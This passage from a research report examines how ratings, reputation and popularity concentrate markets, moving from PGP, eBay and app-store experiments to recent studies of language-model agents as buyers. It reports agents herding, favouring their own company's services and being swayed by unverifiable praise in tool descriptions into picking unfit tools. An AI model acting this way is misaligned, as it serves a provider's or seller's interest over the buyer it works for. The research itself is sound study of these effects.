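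The Russian government's certificate authority lacks such acceptance. Azevedo and colleagues recount that the government set it up after certificate authorities revoked many Russian sites' certificates following Western sanctions over the war in Ukraine. Chrome and Firefox don't accept it, so visitors to sites that use it need a different browser. Sites in other countries also depend on foreign authorities, since those based in the United States issued more than 75 per cent of the certificates in both the EU and the BRICS samples.

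The programmes at least disagree with each other. Ma and colleagues found 30 roots that only Microsoft had ever accepted for websites, including 11 whose applications to Mozilla's list had failed. A user who dislikes one programme's judgement can switch to another only by changing browser or operating system.

### Why PGP stayed small

PGP's record gives some support to the view that strangers can trust each other's identities on a large scale only through shared authorities. A newcomer without contacts in the strong set could verify almost nobody, and many members were too far apart to verify each other. Ulrich and colleagues advised newcomers to get a signature from one of the three authorities, because that would connect them to the whole set at once.

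But most PGP users gave up before the structure of the network could affect them. About 2.7 million keys were on the servers, and nearly nine in ten had no usable signature to or from anyone else. *Rethinking OpenPGP PKI and OpenPGP Public Keyserver* notes that a new user starts with an empty trust file and has to exchange keys face to face, and that the large-scale web of trust had little following outside computer experts. Ulrich and colleagues call the model "very demanding on the user". With certificate authorities, by contrast, visitors to a website don't have to do anything.

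Central authorities weren't enough to make encryption common on the web either. Browsers had shipped with lists of them for years when Let's Encrypt started, yet under 30 per cent of connections were encrypted, according to ISRG's figures. The share rose to about 80 per cent in about five years, once certificates were free and automated. The authorities were there throughout, but the cost and effort fell, which suggests that cost and effort held back PGP as well.

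Software agents could easily do much of the work that PGP requires of its users, such as searching for chains among millions of keys, keeping records on thousands of introducers and renewing signatures on time. But they can't examine a passport in person, and an agent that signs every key it encounters would repeat the mistake of Debian's signing session much faster. A web of trust among agents would need links that take money or effort to create, such as the payments that Ramji and colleagues use.

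Both systems also have an easier task than the purchasing agent, because they certify only identity, while the agent has to judge quality. A machine can check in seconds who controls a domain, and the answer is the same for every buyer, so buyers lose little by sharing an authority. The quality of a service depends on the job and can change with the next software update. Buyers therefore have more reason to want different judges for quality than for identity, but judging quality also takes more work, which could leave them with fewer judges to choose from.

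## What app stores and peer-to-peer markets show about ratings and concentration

Shoppers in app stores and online marketplaces have to judge quality, as the purchasing agent does. Bestsellers in these markets tend to have many good ratings, but the ratings may not have caused the sales. The products could be better, cheaper, or better advertised than their rivals. To find out, researchers have to change what buyers see without changing the products. The few who have done this found that showing buyers what is popular had large effects, and showing them a seller's record had smaller ones.

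### One list of songs, eight histories

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up MusicLab, a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. They ran two experiments with 14,341 visitors in total, most of them young Americans. In each experiment, about 1,400 visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the others at random into eight "worlds" of about 700 people, who could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero, so each world was a separate run of the same market.

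The first experiment listed the songs in random order, and the second put the most downloaded songs at the top. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports a third experiment with older and more international visitors, this time with two worlds and one group that saw no download counts.

| Experiment | Visitors | Songs heard per visitor who saw counts | Gini without counts | Gini with counts |
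|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Random order | 7,149 | 3.8 | Below 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| 2. Sorted by downloads | 7,192 | 3.5 | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| 3. Sorted by downloads, older visitors | 2,930 | 7.2 | 0.27 | Similar to experiment 2 |

All 16 worlds in the first two experiments were more unequal than the groups that saw no counts. Since chance alone decided who saw them, the counts must have caused the difference. The order of the list seems to have mattered a great deal too. With songs in random order, a visitor had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7 per cent chance of listening to an average one. With songs sorted by downloads, the figures were nearly 50 per cent and 5 per cent. (The second experiment also replaced a grid with a single column, so sorting may not explain the whole change.)

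Success also depended on luck. The same song could do well in one world and badly in another, and these differences were larger when the list was sorted. But the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did very well, if the choices of visitors who saw no counts are a fair measure of quality.

Inequality levelled off before the experiments ended, and no song came close to taking all the downloads. That pattern looks more like the urn model with an exponent at or below 1 than the version that ends in monopoly. But 700 visitors may be too few to tell, and Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it.

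A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed some of its 12,207 participants a ranking that reversed the songs' true order of popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

MusicLab's visitors gave songs star ratings but couldn't see each other's ratings. The experiments therefore show what happens when people learn what others chose, not how others rated those choices.

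### What one false vote can do

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of opinions on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They followed 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. According to a press report carried by Observatório da Imprensa, they gave 4,049 of the comments a false up-vote as soon as they appeared, gave 1,942 a false down-vote, and left the rest alone.

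A false up-vote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up. By the end, these comments had scores 25 per cent higher than the untouched ones. False down-votes attracted some further down-votes, but also up-votes that cancelled them out. Taylor, one of the researchers, explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that the false votes brought in more voters without noticeably changing what kind of people voted. At least part of the effect came from readers changing their opinion of the comment.

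The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Its absence in "fun" doesn't fit well with the guess that people follow the crowd more on matters of taste than on matters of fact.

Later experiments had different results. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments (2016)* reports that false up-votes raised the final scores of posts but not of comments, while false down-votes lowered both. In *Culling the herd (2016)*, researchers working with a telecommunications company that rents films online moved films up or down in a list ranked by customers' ratings. Later reviews returned the films to roughly their proper places fairly quickly.

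| What people rated | After a false boost | After a false penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, in the study by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor | 25% higher | No lasting change |
| Posts, in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Comments, in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* | No herding effect | 37% lower |
| Films, in *Culling the herd* | Little lasting effect | Little lasting effect |

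The film researchers tentatively suggest that their customers already knew something about the films from elsewhere. MusicLab used bands its visitors had never heard of, so they had little besides download counts to guide them. If this explanation is right, a false signal does the most damage when buyers have no other evidence. The furniture company's purchasing agent has no other evidence about a seller until it tests that seller.

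### Popular apps and the stores that sell them

App stores publish charts of their bestselling apps, so researchers can look for the same effect where people spend money. In *The Impact of Bestseller Rank on Demand*, Carare (2012) used daily data on the top 100 apps in Apple's App Store to estimate how today's rank affects tomorrow's demand. Customers were willing to pay about $4.50 more for an app at the top of the chart than for the same app unranked, in a store where many apps cost 99 cents. The premium fell steeply over the first few places but remained noticeable down to about 50th place.

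This is a statistical estimate from a real market, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would give. It agrees with MusicLab and concerns the same kind of signal, since a bestseller chart ranks apps by sales, not by how much customers liked them. Some developers have paid people to download their apps in order to climb the charts, which would make little sense if rank had no effect.

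Downloads can fall steeply with rank without a few apps dominating. Suppose an app's downloads are inversely proportional to its rank, so that the second app gets half as many as the first and the tenth gets a tenth. Among 100 such apps, the Gini coefficient is 0.62, higher than in any of MusicLab's first 16 worlds, and the top three apps have 35 per cent of downloads. Yet the HHI is only about 610, too low for the market to count as even moderately concentrated.

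Ratings did not cause the concentration among app stores themselves. Outside China, nearly all smartphone owners get most of their apps from Apple's App Store or Google Play, and a market with two firms has an HHI of at least 5,000. The store comes with the phone's operating system, so customers accept it when they choose the device, as they do with root programmes. For years, Apple also allowed no other store on the iPhone.

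The two layers are connected, because whoever runs the store decides how to sort the apps. MusicLab's designers greatly increased inequality among songs by changing a page layout, and an agent registry that most buyers search would have similar power over its sellers. But sellers on a dominant marketplace can still keep a substantial share of the gains. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, estimated that work on an online labour platform creates a surplus of about $4.24 an hour and that workers get about 46 per cent of it, which is high compared with ordinary employment.

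### What a long record is worth on eBay

On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers review each other after a sale. Sellers with better reviews often get higher prices, but they may also take better photographs or answer questions faster. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, removed these differences by having one person sell as both an established seller and newcomers.

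John Swanson, a dealer in vintage postcards and one of the researchers, had more than 2,000 positive reviews and one negative review. He opened seven new accounts with no reviews. He put together pairs of similar lots, such as two batches of old Valentine cards, and randomly chose which lot to sell from his established account and which from a new one. He listed the two lots in different weeks, with similar descriptions and the same starting price.

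Across the 198 pairs the researchers analysed, Swanson's established account sold 63 per cent of its lots and the new accounts sold 56 per cent. Buyers were willing to pay the established account about 8 per cent more. This advantage is a form of the "dues" that Friedman and Resnick predicted newcomers would have to pay, but it is small for a seller with thousands of good reviews, since the new accounts still made 111 of the 235 sales.

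The result doesn't rule out a larger advantage elsewhere. The newcomers had an expert's skill at describing postcards, which real newcomers may lack. Buyers also never had to choose between the two lots. And a popular seller could sell each lot only once, while a seller of shipping records never runs out.

In a second experiment with 35 pairs, the researchers bought lots from some of the new accounts and left one or two bad reviews saying the item was not as described. Buyers paid these accounts no less. This surprised the researchers, because bad reviews on eBay are rare and predict trouble. In earlier data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive reviews, 0.7 per cent of sales by sellers with a clean record led to a neutral or negative review, compared with 2.5 per cent for sellers who already had one such review, though the second figure rests on only seven sales.

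Part of the reason may be that eBay's auction pages gave only the seller's net score, the number of people who left good reviews minus the number who left bad ones. A seller with 12 good reviews and one bad one had a score of 11, and bidders had to click on it to find the complaint. Resnick and colleagues also summarise a 2004 version of a study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that the percentage of negative reviews affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003.

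### A first job and a first review

Newcomers on eBay could at least attract bids, but new workers on oDesk, an online marketplace for jobs such as data entry, often couldn't get hired. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) suspected that employers were trying fewer newcomers than would be best for the market. An employer who tries a newcomer has to explain the job and risk bad work. If the newcomer turns out well, every other employer benefits from the public review and the worker can ask for higher pay, so no single employer has enough reason to try one.

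Pallais tested this by advertising ten-hour data-entry jobs. From the 3,767 people who applied at $3 an hour or less, she picked 952 at random and offered them work. She rated everyone who took the job from one to five on their performance. Half the group got only a short, uninformative comment, like most comments on the site. In the other half, workers who earned at least four stars got a detailed comment on their speed, accuracy, punctuality and ability to follow directions. She then tracked their oDesk earnings over the next two months, excluding pay from her own job.

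| Workers | Result over two months | Not offered the job | Short comment | Detailed comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier oDesk job | Found work | 12% | 30% | Little different from short comment |
| No earlier oDesk job | Average earnings | $10 | $27 | Little different from short comment |
| Earlier oDesk job | Found work | 55% | 53% | 69% |
| Earlier oDesk job | Average earnings | $121 | $101 | $187 |

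One job and one rating nearly tripled earnings for complete newcomers. For workers who already had some experience, another ordinary rating had no measurable effect, but a detailed comment helped considerably. This roughly matches the assumption in Vellodi's theory of entry that early reviews matter most to the sellers who have the fewest.

Workers' prospects improved because of the reviews. They didn't improve while other employers could see only that someone had hired them, but did as soon as the reviews appeared. A job from Pallais, who had spent less than $17 per worker, raised earnings by about $20 on average after two months and $66 after six. The gains did not all come at other workers' expense, since total employment rose in the kinds of work her hiring affected most, although wages there fell.

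Reviews here helped unknown workers get hired, and detailed reviews then shifted work towards those who had performed well and away from those who hadn't. Seven in ten newcomers who had received a job and a short comment still found no other work in the next two months.

oDesk workers had another way in, which resembles certification. They could join an agency, a group run by an established worker who vouches for its members and takes a share of their pay. Pallais cites earlier research by Christopher Stanton and Catherine Thomas, who found that agency members were much more likely to get a first job and earned more in it. Once employers could see reviews of a worker's own performance, belonging to an agency no longer helped. Workers therefore needed the agency's name only at the beginning, which supports the view that relying on a trusted intermediary during a cold start doesn't have to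 become permanent.

### When almost everyone has five stars

Reviews can sort good sellers from bad ones only if buyers are willing to leave bad reviews. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied about a decade of ratings in a large online labour market. The average rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33 to 85 per cent. They also found rising scores in four other marketplaces.

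Workers might have been getting better, so the researchers compared the stars with what employers wrote. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The text became more favourable, but by much less than the stars did, and the researchers attribute more than half of the increase in stars to lower standards. Employers who called a job "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

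The marketplace had also begun asking employers for a second, private rating that neither the worker nor other employers could see. Private ratings fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28 per cent gave a public rating of four or more stars.

After ten months the marketplace started publishing averages of the private ratings. Each average combined ratings from several employers, so workers usually couldn't tell who had given which. Scores began to rise immediately, but the written comments changed little. Since employers had little reason to fear retaliation, Filippas and colleagues conclude that many gave higher scores because they didn't want to harm a worker's chances. As low scores become rarer, each one does more damage, so employers become even less willing to give them.

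Filippas and colleagues did not measure how rating inflation affects concentration. If employers treat all five-star workers as equally good, inflation might spread work more evenly. But if they break ties by choosing the worker with the most completed jobs, it would favour established workers. Hiring would then depend on popularity where ratings no longer distinguish quality, as under the PageRank rule in Yamamoto and Hayashi's simulation.

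### How software buyers differ

Some of these effects come from limits that software doesn't have. MusicLab's first visitors listened to fewer than four songs each, so being at the top of the list mattered a lot. A purchasing agent can read all eleven listings and every review in seconds, so it has no practical need to stop at the top. It can also consider more than the overall score, unlike the eBay bidders who apparently missed the complaints.

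If agents read every review, bad reviews would have more effect. In the eBay data, one bad review in a short record raises the risk of trouble about three and a half times, so a careful agent would often choose another seller. Rivals could exploit this by posting false complaints. Resnick and colleagues needed only a few purchases through invented accounts to put complaints on a new seller's record. Readers of the news site could undo a false down-vote because they could read the comment and judge it themselves. An agent would have to test a seller of shipping records before it could correct a false complaint.

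Testing would make success depend less on luck, but it may not spread business more widely. In the third MusicLab experiment, visitors listened to twice as many songs as in the second. Differences between worlds seemed to shrink, and Salganik and Watts suspect that good songs no longer went unnoticed, but downloads were about as unequal as before. This evidence is thin, because the experiment had only two worlds and a different group of people, but it fits Rosen's theory of superstars. Business could concentrate on the best seller even more for shipping records than for songs, because listeners have different tastes, while most buyers of shipping records want the same thing, accuracy. One seller could therefore win the market even if no ratings were published.

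Cheap tests should make it easier for newcomers to get a first customer. Pallais spent almost $17 to try out a worker, whereas 20 test questions to a data seller cost 40 cents. At that price, an agent might try unknown sellers for its own benefit, but it would have little reason to publish the results, because its owner's competitors could use them for free. About half of eBay's buyers left reviews anyway, which Resnick and colleagues put down to courtesy. Software will leave reviews only if someone has told it to or designed it to. If agents keep their results private, a good newcomer has to prove itself again to each buyer, and buyers that don't run tests will keep choosing sellers with a public record.

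Software also needn't pity a seller, which removes one cause of inflated ratings, but it could still face retaliation. In a public registry that links each review to a payment address, a seller could refuse to serve its critics or charge them more, and agents that depend on the seller would learn to give five stars. Buyers could reduce the problem by publishing measurements instead of stars, such as 19 correct answers out of 20, much as Pallais's detailed comments reported speed and accuracy. Standards for such a figure can't drift upwards as standards for stars did, although a dishonest reviewer can still make it up.

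## How AI agents choose providers in experiments

Researchers have begun running similar experiments with language models as the buyers. In the two that allow a comparison with people, the models concentrated on the same options more than people did. Reputation can't fully explain this, because models often favour the same option even when they see no ratings. The evidence is still preliminary. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of the field, finds early signs that demand from AI buyers is more uniform than human demand, but notes that few people have studied how this affects markets.

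### MusicLab with language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the MusicLab experiment with 13 language models. They used 48 newly generated songs, which no model could know from its training, and supplied titles and lyrics instead of sound. Each agent received the profile of an invented listener, picked four songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without knowing what others had recommended. In another 16 worlds of 720 agents, the agents saw running totals of recommendations. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order, and eight listed the most recommended songs first.

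To measure the effect of the totals, the researchers compared each song's share of recommendations with its share when agents chose alone. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/qₙ)

where p is a song's share with totals and q its share without them. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure when songs were in random order and four times when they were sorted. These ratios sound larger than they are, because divergence grows faster than the shares themselves. If two songs would have split the market equally and herding makes it 60 to 40, a divergence nine times as large means a split of about 79 to 21.

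The first agents in a world had a lasting influence. When lists were sorted, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did, both for all 13 models and for people. When the order was random, this still held for 12 of the models but not for people.

Models that reason at length before answering herded less than other models. Their worlds differed from each other only slightly more than human worlds did, while the other models' worlds differed more than twice as much. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability also herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when songs were sorted.

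The comparison with people is rough, since MusicLab's visitors heard music and downloaded it, while the agents read lyrics and recommended them. The comparison between agents that saw totals and agents that didn't is much firmer, and it shows that a public count of past choices, such as a registry might display next to each seller, can by itself make AI buyers converge. But no seller in this experiment had a price or a limit on customers, and nobody lost anything by choosing badly.

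### A freight market with AI shippers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, built a market with prices and capacity limits. Suppose the furniture company and 49 other firms each have one load to send by truck every day for 30 days, and 20 carriers compete for the work. A language model chooses carriers for each firm according to one of five priorities, such as low cost or reliability. It receives every carrier's price, customer rating, number of rated shipments, daily capacity and degree of specialisation, then ranks its top three. The load goes to the highest-ranked carrier that still has room. If all three are full, the load stays in the warehouse and the firm bears the cost of the delay.

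The carriers' combined capacity is 1.3 times the expected demand. A carrier that has to turn work away raises its price the next day, by 5 per cent if requests were one and a half times its capacity. After each delivery, the customer leaves a positive review with a probability equal to the carrier's true reliability. Some carriers start with a long record, and a few start with none. Most runs used GPT-5.4-mini, and others used Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

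The researchers measured concentration as the three most popular carriers' share of first choices, counting recent choices more heavily. A choice loses 5 per cent of its weight each day, so a two-week-old choice counts about half as much as a new one. If shippers chose at random, the top three would have about 18 per cent.

On the first day they had 79 per cent. The shippers had read similar information and come to the same conclusion independently, since they had no past dealings and couldn't see each other's choices. In one set of carriers examined closely, the favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers, and all three companies' models picked it most often. This is monoculture, in which many buyers use the same or similar models and so tend to make the same choices. The ratings already on display may have helped the shippers find the favourite, but it attracted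 them without a growing record.

The favourite carrier then ran out of trucks. Shippers that it turned away went to their second or third choice. Its price also rose, and shippers that cared about cost began to try cheap carriers with few or no reviews. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74 to about 12 per cent. In the same run, a carrier with a true reliability of 90 per cent started with a rating of 25 per cent, based on four reviews, and finished with a rating of 84 per cent after carrying 81 loads. Newcomers often struggle to find work in human marketplaces, but they found it here because the established carriers were full.

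By the end of the month, the top three's share had settled at about 42 per cent. This improvement came at shippers' expense, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight and their gains from trade halved. When prices responded more slowly, the favourite lost customers more slowly but ended up with about the same share. Capacity limits caused most of the dispersal of customers, and prices affected its speed.

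### Longer lists and better information

The number of carriers a platform shows can also affect concentration. When GPT shippers each saw a random selection of up to ten carriers, the top three finished with 26 to 31 per cent of first choices. Their share rose to 40 per cent with 15 carriers and was slightly higher with all 20. Gemini followed the same pattern and reached 51 per cent. Claude stayed at 25 to 31 per cent however long the list was, although it had the same favourite on the first day. The study does not establish why.

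When the favourite was on a list of three, a shipper chose it 57 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent on a list of 20. But with longer lists, more shippers saw the same carriers and could crowd onto the same few. This is a drawback of software's ability to read every listing. The furniture company's purchasing agent makes a better-informed choice if it reads about all eleven data sellers, but if every other agent does the same, their choices become more alike.

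The researchers also varied what GPT shippers could see, with all 20 carriers listed. The table compares the results with the 46 per cent average from ten runs of the standard market, including the five that produced the 42 per cent figure above.

| Change to the market | Top three's final share of first choices | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| None: customer ratings update after each delivery | 46% | 10 |
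| Ratings stay frozen at their starting values | 43% | 10 |
| Shippers see true reliability instead of ratings | 46% | 10 |
| Shippers also see each carrier's recent popularity | About 44% | 5 |
| The list keeps a fixed order | About 42% | 5 |
| GPT, Claude and Gemini each serve a third of shippers | 41% | 5 |
| Shippers also see each carrier's remaining capacity | 29% | 5 |

Only the last change had a clear effect. Shippers that could see how much room each carrier had left avoided those that were nearly full, so there was much less crowding at the start. The HHI of first-day choices fell from about 3,100, which is highly concentrated, to about 1,100. Fewer loads went unserved, and shippers' gains roughly doubled.

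Neither replacing ratings with the truth nor freezing them made a detectable difference. If growing records had been the main cause of concentration, freezing the ratings should have reduced it noticeably. But with ten runs, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about ten percentage points. Results varied from 31 to 69 per cent between runs, mostly because each run had different carriers and loads.

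The popularity score had little effect in the freight experiment, though download counts and recommendation totals had large effects in both versions of MusicLab. Besides popularity, the freight shippers could see prices, ratings and capacities, while the song agents could see only titles until they had chosen what to read. This fits the human experiments, where popularity seems to matter most when buyers know little else.

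The most important limit of the freight study is that reliability never affected delivery. A carrier with a reliability of 30 per cent was as likely to deliver its loads as one with 90 per cent, so a shipper that ignored the ratings lost nothing. The result doesn't show that good ratings would have no effect on a market where bad providers cause losses. For the purchasing agent, by contrast, the quality of the shipping records is the only reason to prefer one seller to another.

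All 50 shippers used the same prompt except for their stated priority. Real companies would give their agents different instructions, tools and contracts, so Ezaki and colleagues treat the agreement on the first day as a worst case. Carriers in the simulation couldn't enter, leave or plan ahead, and the study had no human comparison group.

### Favourites among equivalent tools

The freight shippers may have had good reason to agree, since their favourite was cheap and reliable. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when no choice is better than another. They put together ten groups of tools and wrote 100 requests for each. Each group had five online tools that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather. Seven models saw only the tools' names, descriptions and technical parameters, with no customer ratings. The researchers ran each request five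 times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once.

Without bias, each of the five tools in a group would get 20 per cent of the group's requests. Depending on the model, 25 to 37 per cent of choices would have had to move to a different tool for an even split. For example, a group is 37 per cent away from an even split if one tool gets 57 per cent of requests and the other four get about 11 per cent each. Five of the seven models tended to favour the same tools, so a company that switched from one of these models to another would often end up with the same provider.

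Models were more likely to choose a tool if its description closely matched the request, but the features the researchers measured explained less than 40 per cent of the variation. Exposure to a tool in training also affected choices. When the researchers gave a small model extra training on text about one rarely chosen tool, the tool's share of selections rose from 0.6 to 12.8 per cent. A provider that people have written about for years may have a similar advantage over a newcomer with an equally good service.

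### A reputation learned in training

The same thing happens with well-known websites. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers compared items from different sites that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the list. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. Ten models preferred Booking.com, for instance, and six avoided Expedia. Ten of the 12 most common sites were never preferred by one model and avoided by another.

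These preferences could outweigh how well an item met the requirements. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose exactly one of them.

| Where the worse item came from | Where the better item came from | How often the agent chose the worse item |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred site | An avoided site | 68% |
| A neutral site | A neutral site | 19% |
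| An avoided site | A preferred site | 2% |

A preferred site might still have had better items in ways the list of requirements missed. To check, Song and colleagues swapped the site names on pairs of items and changed nothing else. All 12 models chose the same item more often when it carried a preferred site's name, by 2.5 to 65 percentage points depending on the model and the kind of search.

Another of their experiments suggests how such a preference can arise. They invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. In one version of the training, the better product carried the first shop's name 80 per cent of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70 to 75 per cent of the time when both products were equally good. In another version, the figure was 20 per cent, and the models then chose that shop about a quarter of the time.

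In effect, a model can learn a seller's reputation during training and apply it to every later purchase. Nobody publishes this reputation, so a seller can't see or dispute it, and better work may not improve it until someone trains a new model. Agents also tended to assume that a preferred shop was cheap when a product page didn't give a price. Showing the same suitable price for both products reduced that shop's advantage by 3 to 28 points.

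Hiding the names would weaken these preferences, but it would also remove information that buyers may have good reason to use. For example, a purchasing agent couldn't avoid a company that had cheated it before.

### Models that favour their own company's services

Some models favor services from the company that made them. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 programming tasks, such as storing files or sending messages, that comparable services from several companies could handle. Six of the ten models that had ties to one of these companies chose that company's services significantly more often than the three independent models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points.

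The bias was usually stronger when models worked as agents writing ten-file programs. All seven affiliated models in this test favoured their own company, by up to 39.2 points. Early choices also tended to recur. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, 90 per cent of its choices in later files with unrelated tasks were also Google services. Part of this pattern may reflect the model's existing preference for Google rather than the influence of the first choice.

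This kind of bias creates several hubs instead of one. In a messaging task, for example, Amazon's models used Amazon's service, while all the others used Google's. Purchases may be spread across providers if buyers use models from many companies, but if most buyers use one company's model, that company's services gain an advantage unrelated to ratings. The task also shows that the two kinds of preference can combine, since even models without ties to Google chose its service.

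### How sellers and updates can change the favourite

A seller can influence agents through the text of its listing. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose between pairs of tools and added praise with no factual content to one description. Four such phrases together raised that tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. A single claim that the tool was popular with developers raised it by 16 to 18 points, although the models had no way to check it. Position on the list had a larger effect. When the descriptions were identical, the first tool's share was 72 points higher than the second's.

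Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. In tasks with a numerical requirement, such as sending an e-mail to 120 people, the smaller model chose a tool whose limit was too low 16 per cent of the time without praise and 51 per cent of the time with it. Putting the limits in separate fields and removing the praise raised its correct choices from 49 to 88 per cent. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that didn't cover the right country or language.

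Sales language is unlikely to create a lasting hub by itself, because every seller can use it. Wang shows that in a simple market model, all sellers add praise and their shares return to where they started. The experiments also suggest that a poor rating can counteract praise. In an exploratory study of five models, showing a three-star rating on the praised tool reduced its share by 13 to 42 points.

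Other experiments confirm that agents respond to ratings, though not very precisely. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where they could vary prices, ratings and reviews. Higher ratings and more reviews made the models more likely to buy a product. But when one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29 per cent of the time.

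The models' choices also differed more in this shop than in the freight market. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some stapler brands got no sales from any of the three. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, sales shifted substantially between products, and the model switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top row. A leading seller could therefore suddenly lose its position because of a model update, without doing anything wrong.

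### Buyers that crowd onto low prices

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied a market in which customers have to trust an expert, as van owners have to trust a mechanic. Each customer has a large or a small problem, with equal probability, but only the expert can tell which. A major repair fixes either problem and costs the expert 6, while a minor repair costs 2 but fixes only a small problem. A successful repair is worth 10 to the customer, who can instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

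An expert can cheat by doing too little, doing too much, or charging for a major repair after doing a minor one. The study compared a free market with one where customers could verify which repair they got, which rules out overcharging. In a third version, liability required experts to fix the problem. All the experts and customers were copies of GPT-5.1. In single-round markets, every customer took part when experts were liable. Without liability, customers mostly stayed away unless prices were very low.

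In the longer markets, four experts and four customers met for 16 rounds under the first two sets of rules. Half of these markets had private reputation: each expert kept the same label, so customers could remember how it had treated them. In the other half, the labels changed every round. Customers in both halves never saw each other's experiences. The researchers also gave the experts different goals and compared the results with a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in which people played nearly the same game.

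The table gives the average number of customers per expert in a round, leaving out experts who had none. This average would be about 1.5 if all four customers chose at random, and 4 if they all chose the same expert.

| Who took part, and the AI experts' goal | Free market, no reputation | Free market, reputation | Verifiable repairs, no reputation | Verifiable repairs, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
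| People | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| AI: no stated goal | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| AI: own profit | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| AI: fairness | 3.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| AI: highest joint profit | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

Human customers spread out across experts about as much as if they had chosen at random, while AI customers crowded together under all the rules. Reputation can't have caused this, because crowding was just as strong when customers couldn't recognise the experts. Letting customers recognise them reduced crowding in seven of the eight comparisons. Erlei and Meub attribute the crowding mainly to price, since the AI customers gave little weight to the experts' incentives to cheat and chose experts with low prices.

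The figures show crowding within a round, but not whether the same expert won most of the 16 rounds or several took turns being the cheapest. Each market also had only four customers, so a small shift in their choices makes a large difference. The human experiment paid experts even when they had no customers, which may have affected their prices.

Private reputation didn't reliably protect customers either. In the free market, it raised customers' combined earnings from 103 to 184 when experts had no stated goal. When experts pursued their own profit, it cut those earnings from 160 to 55, about half of what customers would have received by staying out of the market. These customers kept returning to experts that cheated them as long as prices were low enough. An agent that buys shipping records on price alone could make the same mistake, especially if it never finds out which records were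 wrong.

### When the favourite never fills up

Neither market simulation combines a public record with losses from bad service. The freight market had public ratings, but they didn't predict anything that mattered to shippers. In the expert market, cheating hurt customers, but each customer knew only its own history. It is therefore still unknown whether public ratings would make AI buyers more or less concentrated when quality matters. The experiments do show that AI buyers can concentrate without a growing public record, because they share preferences or chase the same low price.

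The freight market dispersed that demand because trucks fill up. A seller of shipping records has no such limit, so its rivals wouldn't get the overflow that gave unrated carriers their first reviews. Ezaki and colleagues came closer to this case in a calculation that repeated the shippers' first-day choices without letting changes in capacity, prices or ratings affect them. The top three carriers received 80 per cent of each day's choices when each list had 20 carriers, and 44 per cent when each list had three.

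These figures are only a rough guide to software markets, because real buyers could learn from bad service and rivals could cut prices or improve. Still, they suggest that for cheap queries, buyers using similar models could give a few sellers most of the market from the first day.

If most purchasing agents run on a few models with similar preferences, those models also act as a rating agency, even in a market with many competing scoring services. Better models may not solve the problem. In two of the model families that Song and colleagues tested, newer models had stronger preferences for particular websites than older ones. However, Hashemi and colleagues found less herding in more capable models, and Blankenstein and colleagues found less bias towards particular tools in larger ones.

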